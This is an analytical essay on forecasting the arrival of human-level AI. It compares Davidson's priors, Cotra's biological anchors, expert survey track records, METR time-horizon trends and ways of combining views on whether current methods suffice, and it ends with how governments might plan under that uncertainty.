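| 1/1000 | 21% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

A great optimist and a great pessimist can end up with the same forecast. The optimist was so sure of quick success that she takes its absence almost as proof of impossibility, while the pessimist has learned very little and still expects a long wait. Davidson finds the optimist's conclusion implausible and considers this a good reason to keep f below 1/20. A reader convinced by the arguments from the brain and evolution would also start by giving impossibility a probability well below 20%.

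### Are the trials alike?

Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, was also posted on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called the assumption of a constant chance "obvious nonsense". Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but by the late nineteenth century, after a long series of discoveries about electricity and materials, there were dozens of designs.

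Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials for the filament of his bulb. If he had happened to try carbonised cotton first, it would have worked. The two examples are compatible, because other people had worked out what an electric bulb needed by Edison's time but nobody had by the Greeks'. Edison's trials were therefore alike, while the Greeks' would have been hopeless.

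Davidson tested how much the assumption matters by supposing that AGI has several parts, all of which researchers must achieve. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. With two parts, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. The probability rises because the extra requirements make success in the early years almost impossible, so more of the fixed 25% falls later.

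This result depends on not knowing how many parts are missing. If forecasters do know, the probability can be very different. Suppose that exactly two independent parts are missing and that Laplace's rule gives each a 19.8% chance of being found by 2036. The chance of finding both by then is 0.198², or about 4%. With three missing parts, it is under 1%. Real parts would not be independent, since progress on one usually helps with another, but even partial knowledge of a route could change the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

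### When did the trying start?

Critics can also object that 1956 is an arbitrary starting year. With f at 1/300, starting in 1956 gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000 raises it to 4.8%, and starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to reduce reasoning to symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the assumption that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 0.2%.

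But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technical progress than a recent one, so it should count for less. Davidson weighted the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, those seven thousand years count as 139 to 220 modern ones, and the forecast is about 3%. The starting date affects the forecast more for people who begin with a high f or count computing power, because they have more failures to account for.

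### What the woman in isolation never hears

Davidson wanted a starting point that people could adjust, so he left out all evidence about AI itself, including what existing systems can do, how fast they are improving and what researchers think. In 2021 he thought the most obvious adjustment was downwards, since the systems of the time were clearly not about to become AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his 8% estimate to 4.6%.

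The omission is more serious now. In 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 63%, yet the formula counts that year as one more failure, the same as 1975. The woman in isolation gives a sensible answer to Davidson's question, but she would not know that computers can hold a conversation, and almost everyone today does.

She does hear about the growth in effort, and computing power has grown faster than in Davidson's cautious scenario, where the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an Epoch AI figure of about 3.6-fold growth per year. At that rate, training runs grow 2,200-fold in about six years instead of sixteen.

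The next table converts each kind of effort into ordinary years, with f still at 1/300. It assumes the total amount of research keeps growing by 11% a year and computing power keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Kind of trial | Ordinary years of failure by the end of 2026 | Ordinary years in 2027–2036 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
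| Computing power | 230 | 61 | 10% |

At the pace of Davidson's cautious scenario, the probability based on computing power would have been about 4%. It reaches 10% only if the fast growth continues for another decade, which would make the largest training run about 370,000 times the size of today's. If growth stopped at the end of 2030, the probability would again be about 4%. Past growth slightly lowers the forecast, because it adds to the effort that has so far failed to produce human-level AI.

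The figure for research is less certain, because the number of published papers is only a rough guide to the number of researchers. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. If total research has grown that fast since 2020 and keeps doing so, the figure for research would be 8.5% instead of 5%. Weighting the table's three rows equally gives about 6%, before allowing for the chance that human-level AI is impossible. So the growth in effort since 2021 roughly offsets six more years of failure and the shorter time left until 2036, but the probability is still small.

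### Training at the scale of a brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, produced a much more specific forecast by assuming a route. She supposed that developers would get human-level AI by training neural networks with enough computing power, and used biology to estimate how much would be enough. Her method, known as biological anchors, has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Davidson cites a median estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, by another colleague, Joseph Carlsmith.
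2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a machine on that scale. The answer depends on whether it has to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. A very high alternative is the number of operations in all animal brains during the whole of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹.
3. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement.
4. Estimate how quickly the largest available training run will grow, given falling prices and rising spending.
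5. For each anchor, find the year in which the available computing power meets the requirement, then average the results, giving more weight to the more plausible anchors.

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. A simplified version with steady growth shows how such a date depends on its ingredients. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. (That 3.6 matches Epoch AI's figure for computing power alone only by coincidence.)

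| Operations needed | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, a millionfold mistake about the requirement shifts the date by only about six years. A mistake about the growth rate can matter more, as Cotra's forecast showed. She estimated that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

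Cotra's estimate relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, which she adjusted towards slower progress. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems, where many easy gains remain, than on problems researchers have already studied heavily. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on this part of the model.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that the algorithm forecast had very little support, though his main complaint was that everything depended on the price of computing continuing to fall. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had used single values for uncertain quantities, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Astral Codex Ten now calls typical.

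Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism went further. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to find a new method that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. A forecast in 1900 of how efficiently people could use engines, for example, would not have helped anyone predict the aeroplane. He also argued that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would have decades to find something better.

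Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such new method has appeared and that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner. This is a little generous to both, because AGI has not arrived by Cotra's or Davidson's standard, and nobody can yet say which date was closer. Cotra's largest error also bears on Yudkowsky's complaint, because it was in algorithmic progress, the part of her calculation that accounts for undiscovered ideas. A steady supply of smaller discoveries upset her forecast, rather than the one great discovery he expected.

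In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. The next year, Davidson published a new version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this "matches the current vibes". That match is weak support for the forecast, particularly since the growth rates come from the same boom that shaped current opinion.

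All these revisions keep Cotra's assumption that enough training with existing methods will produce human-level AI. The effect of that assumption is clearest in Davidson's work. He gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100 in a forecast that didn't assume a route, but two years later his model that assumed one gave a 50% chance by 2043.

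## How should expert judgement and knowledge of a route be combined in a forecast?

Davidson's two forecasts differ in whether they assume that existing methods are enough. Someone who is unsure about this has to decide how much weight to give each possibility, and will probably want to know which experts have been right about AI so far.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted smaller achievements. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander checked their forecasts in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue, although his table seems to show eight late ones.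 The only clear failure he found among the respondents' 90% estimates was their prediction that AI would have beaten the best human Angry Birds players by then.

AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group in 2022, with much worse results. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI reached earlier than this group's median date, and none that it reached later. For eight of the nine, respondents had put the chance of success by then below 10%. AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

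Alexander suspects that researchers had a default wait in mind for a fairly hard problem and gave it whenever they were asked. If so, the 2016 group was partly lucky. The 2022 group was not much better than chance at predicting which tasks AI would master first, since the correlation between its predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Forecasts over a year or two have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in their careers in AI, who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the following 18 months and several other groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Some members of that panel are superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy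 in earlier forecasting tournaments.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
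| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

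The good result on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because the best score rose from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and people who answered late were forecasting over a shorter period. The mathematics result in the last row has not yet been formally validated, which Todd says could take years.

Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score had reached 94% by September. He blames two mistakes. He had placed many forecasts halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued. He had also treated progress as a steady gain in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% was about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

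Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August 2026, it marked four as missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The verdicts differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction as missed even if it comes true a few months late. Anthropic says that by mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80% of the company's own code. But the ledger also lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and allowing a few extra months would not make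 that one correct.

People also claim to know more than they do. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen inside more than half of them.

### From next year's scores to human-level AI

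Skill at predicting benchmark scores may be weak evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. Two people can both correctly predict a score of 40%, while one sees it as a large step towards human-level AI and the other sees it as progress at taking tests.

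In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. In an AI Impacts survey that used the same definition that same winter, the corresponding year was 2042.

The tests are also unusually tidy. A program can check whether a piece of code works, and developers can train a model by rewarding the attempts that pass. Running a café can't be checked this way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reports that AI managers still do badly at running real shops and cafés. Wiblin thinks one of the largest open questions is how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones.

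Most evidence of forecasting skill covers periods much shorter than twenty years. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. AI also seems harder to forecast than other subjects. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, users beat Laplace's rule on 56 questions about AI, but by a margin only about 70% as large as their margin on all questions.

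Finally, the past 18 months are closer to one test than to many, because most of the results in the table depended on whether the same boom would continue. Anyone who expected it to continue was right about mathematics, software and revenue for the same reason.

### One forecast from two cases

The uncertainty about the route can go into the forecast directly. A forecaster estimates how soon human-level AI would come if the present route is enough, and how soon if it isn't, then combines the estimates:

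P(by T) = P(feasible) × [w × P(by T, if the present route suffices) + (1 − w) × P(by T, if it does not)]

Here w is the probability that scaling and refining today's language models would eventually produce human-level AI. Both probabilities in the brackets assume that human-level AI is feasible in principle.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that it is feasible and gives the present route even odds of sufficing. She thinks human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years if the route suffices and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast for the next ten years is

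0.95 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 38%

These numbers and those in the table are invented. The table varies only w, and its last column assumes that the annual chance of success is constant within each case.

| w | Chance within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 61 |
| 25% | 24% | 44 |
| 50% | 38% | 18 |
| 75% | 52% | 9 |
| 90% | 61% | 7 |

Two people who agree about everything except whether the present route is enough can therefore forecast dates more than fifty years apart. Doubts about feasibility matter much less here. If the first woman were only 85% sure that human-level AI is feasible, her ten-year forecast would fall from 38% to 34%.

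Experts who think AGI requires more new ideas tend to expect it later. Sarma and colleagues say that whether scaling is enough is "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting AGI. They describe a group who think it is enough and expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think targeted new ideas will be needed mostly say the 2030s or 2040s, and those who want a more radical departure may say the 2050s or later. Toby Ord told Wiblin that his dates depend largely on whether progress needs steady improvement by trial and error, which current models may manage, or rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce.

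### Counting the missing ideas

The 10% in the example is the hardest of these numbers to justify, because it concerns methods that nobody has found. One way to estimate it is to suppose that some number of breakthroughs are missing and that they arrive independently at a steady average rate. If one arrives every five years on average, the expected number in t years is x = t ÷ 5, and

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−x)

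P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x)

| Breakthroughs needed | All found within 5 years | All found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough can therefore still expect it soon. If two breakthroughs are missing and they arrive at this rate, the 10% in the earlier example becomes 59%, and the ten-year forecast rises from 38% to 61%. The value of w then hardly matters, since changing it from 10% to 90% only raises the forecast from 57% to 65%. Different views about the route explain most of the disagreement about dates only if missing ideas come slowly. If one arrives every twenty years, the chance of finding two within ten years is 9%, close to the original 10%.

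The rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Someone who counts every advance as large as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, will find several in the past decade, but very few if they count only ideas as fundamental as the neural network. People may choose a rate that fits the date they already believe, so it is best to run the model with several rates.

It also leaves out a good deal:

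- Engineers need time to turn an idea into a working system. Physicists took about four years to get from the discovery of fission to a reactor. If a breakthrough in AI took as long, researchers would have to find everything within six years to succeed within ten, and the probabilities for one and two breakthroughs would fall to 70% and 34%.
- Nobody knows how many ideas are missing. If one and five are equally likely, the ten-year probability is 46%, an average of two very different cases.
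- Breakthroughs are not independent. One may make the next obvious, as fission did for the chain reaction, or researchers may all pursue the same popular method and neglect the one they need.
- AI may speed up the search. If it doubled the rate after five years, the ten-year probabilities for one and two breakthroughs would rise to 95% and 80%.

Nobody knows how large the last effect would be. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, research might go ten or twenty times as fast, or only twice as fast because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. If today's systems can't find the missing ideas themselves, AI would speed up other work but not the search for those ideas.

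### Following a line upwards

A forecaster who sets w at or near 100% can concentrate on how fast the present route is advancing. The measure most people use comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length is the AI's 50% time horizon. It doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it demands more reliable success. If the doubling time stays the same, then

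horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

The next table starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published for Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
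| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress. Its median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. For the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, its growth would then have to slow abruptly to one doubling every two and a half years or more. The median answers to the two questions may come from different experts, but it looks as though many experts extended the trend for one question and relied on a general sense of how far off the milestone was for the other.

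Wiblin gives several reasons not to read too much into METR's chart. The tasks are cleanly specified software problems, which may be what AI does best. The people who set the benchmark times were new to the code, and somebody who knew it well might need only a tenth as long for some tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

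These cautions affect a forecast differently. If the human times are ten times too long, correcting them delays the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace. But if a third of the tasks require an ability that AI lacks and training doesn't supply, more doublings on the other tasks won't enable AI to do that third.

The trend could also run out of computing power. Wiblin expects the AI industry to use a huge share of the world's new chips by 2030. After that, it could no longer expand by taking chips from phones and gaming, so training runs would probably grow more slowly.

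### Scenarios that slip and crowds that swing

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turns such trends into a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. In 2026, the Project found that actual progress had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between early 2028 and early 2029.

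However, an average pace hides large differences. In the scenario, the leading company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year then. The scenario's graders wrote in a reply published by Second Thoughts that company valuations had been rising at only 44% of the predicted speed when the graders first checked, but were about on the predicted trend a few months later.

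Dividing by the pace works only if every remaining step just takes effort, and one step may also require a new idea. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its scenario has continual learning arriving in early 2027. If that requires a new idea, progress could run at 90% of the scenario's speed until that step and then stop for years. The forecast would then have set a date for a breakthrough that researchers still had to make, even though it appears to assume a complete route.

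The people who wrote the scenario know that it may be wrong. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed his dates. A few years ago, his median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. In 2026, his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

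The dates on Metaculus have moved more erratically. In one question that Alexander followed, about a fairly undemanding kind of general AI, the forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for, as he puts it, "approximately no reason", before dropping sharply in the spring of 2022. Many users credited that drop to Google's new PaLM model, which used no fundamentally new technology but did better because Google had trained it with more computing power. One user in effect raised w, writing that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore".

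Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But it did not move steadily, and moving a date later is not necessarily a mistake. Many forecasters had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become good at everything else. They moved their dates later during 2025 because, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes, the models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Then coding agents improved so much in late 2025 that opinion reversed within about two months.

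When a model's forecast date changes, its publisher can show which assumption changed. Metaculus users can explain their own changes, but the combined forecast may move because different people took part. A model is therefore easier to correct, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Whose numbers go into the formula?

A forecaster who defers to experts still has to choose which experts. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers were mostly leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median was nine years earlier than in the latest large survey of AI researchers and seventeen years earlier than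 that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although the definitions differ. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, so this group's answers are probably skewed towards early dates.

The people at the summit named similar median years, which doesn't show that each of them was confident in their own estimate. Kokotajlo's median would fall among theirs, but his 80% range is more than two decades wide.

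An obvious rule is to give more weight to people who have been right before, as Metaculus does when it combines its users' forecasts. For two experts with different views, the rule can be written as

new odds = old odds × (chance the first gave to what happened ÷ chance the second gave it)

If Lifland and Erdil had both given a certain benchmark result a 40% chance, the ratio would be 1, and that result would give no reason to favour either. This is roughly what happened in the AI Digest survey. An event can change the two sides' weights only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand.

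Major mathematical discoveries may be such an event. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the recent progress in July 2025, and that the critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". But most people who expected AGI soon didn't predict the progress, and Todd had given a breakthrough of that kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If a typical sceptic had given it half that chance, the result would double the odds in favour of Todd's view. Someone who began with w at 50%, and who took Todd's view and the sceptic's to represent the two cases, would then raise w to 67%. The ten-year forecast from the earlier example would rise from 38% to about 48%.

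Even this may be too much, because a person can doubt the present route to human-level AI and still expect it to master mathematics. Wiblin had expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics because computers can check so much of the work, and an earlier AI discovery in the field had barely changed his forecast dates. A sceptic whose doubts concern cafés and robots has no reason to revise them after a success in mathematics.

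Ord proposes giving weight to several experts rather than picking the best one. He thinks a mix of the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be reasonable. He argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to be right, though in an ordinary disagreement between equals each is right about half the time. This is a persuasive reason to keep the range wide, but it helps less with choosing the middle of the range, because replacing Erdil with a second forecaster like Kokotajlo would move the date by years.

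Equal weights are still a sensible starting point, given how few scored forecasts there are to show which experts are more accurate. But each view about the route should get equal weight, rather than each expert. Otherwise the view with the most published forecasters gets the most weight just because it is popular.

### Deciding before the route is settled

Someone who has to act on a forecast can follow one of three broad policies. The first is to adopt the median of a large survey. This takes little work and prevents people from choosing the date they like, but it doesn't show how unstable the date is. A planner who in 2022 adopted the AI Impacts date of 2060 would have had to move it 18 years earlier after the survey of December 2024.

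Another approach is to follow one's own model, as Kokotajlo does. Readers can then see the reasons for the date, and the forecaster knows what evidence should change it. But every probability in the model depends on an assumption about the route that the model can't test.

The remaining policy is to combine the cases and accept a wide range of dates. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge work a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't entirely follow the argument for the earlier ones. He also leaves some probability for very late dates in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". A forecast this wide still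 gives a probability for any period, which is what most decisions need, though a critic could say that it hardly risks being wrong.

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion now on preparations that would prevent $50 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived within ten years, but would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of human-level AI arriving in that time is above 20%.

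| Policy | Chance within ten years | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the survey median, 2042, as the date | Effectively none | Don't prepare |
| Follow a model that assumes the present route suffices | 66.5% | Prepare |
| Follow a model that assumes it does not | 9.5% | Don't prepare |
| Mix the two models equally | 38% | Prepare |

The survey looks bad here only because the government treated the median as a deadline. In the 2023 round, the average respondent's probabilities implied roughly a 30% chance of HLMI by 2037, which would also have justified preparing. The choice of policy matters less when the preparations are very cheap, since even a 9.5% chance can then justify them, or when they are so expensive that even a believer in the present route would refuse them.

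Planning only for the most likely period would also be a mistake. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period, even if Kokotajlo's probabilities were exactly right.

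Long projects remain worthwhile when a forecast spreads over a wide range of dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. So the book has about a four in five chance of having its influence before transformative AI arrives. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or finishing a doctorate. For society as a whole, he recommends that different people specialise in different periods.

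One commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts much of this but thinks most people should still focus on AI arriving early, because work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is often no use if it comes early. The argument is good for work that stays useful, such as a security test that companies could use in any year, but weaker for a campaign that depends on who is in power now, since many of those people will have left office by 2035.

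Some decisions can wait for more evidence about the route, and Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose in advance what evidence would make them act. Their examples are AI that can complete, by itself, software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But such evidence is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If METR's 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass two working weeks around the end of 2027. A government that needs two years to train inspectors or pass a law, and wants to be ready by 2029, would have to begin before the horizon reached that length.
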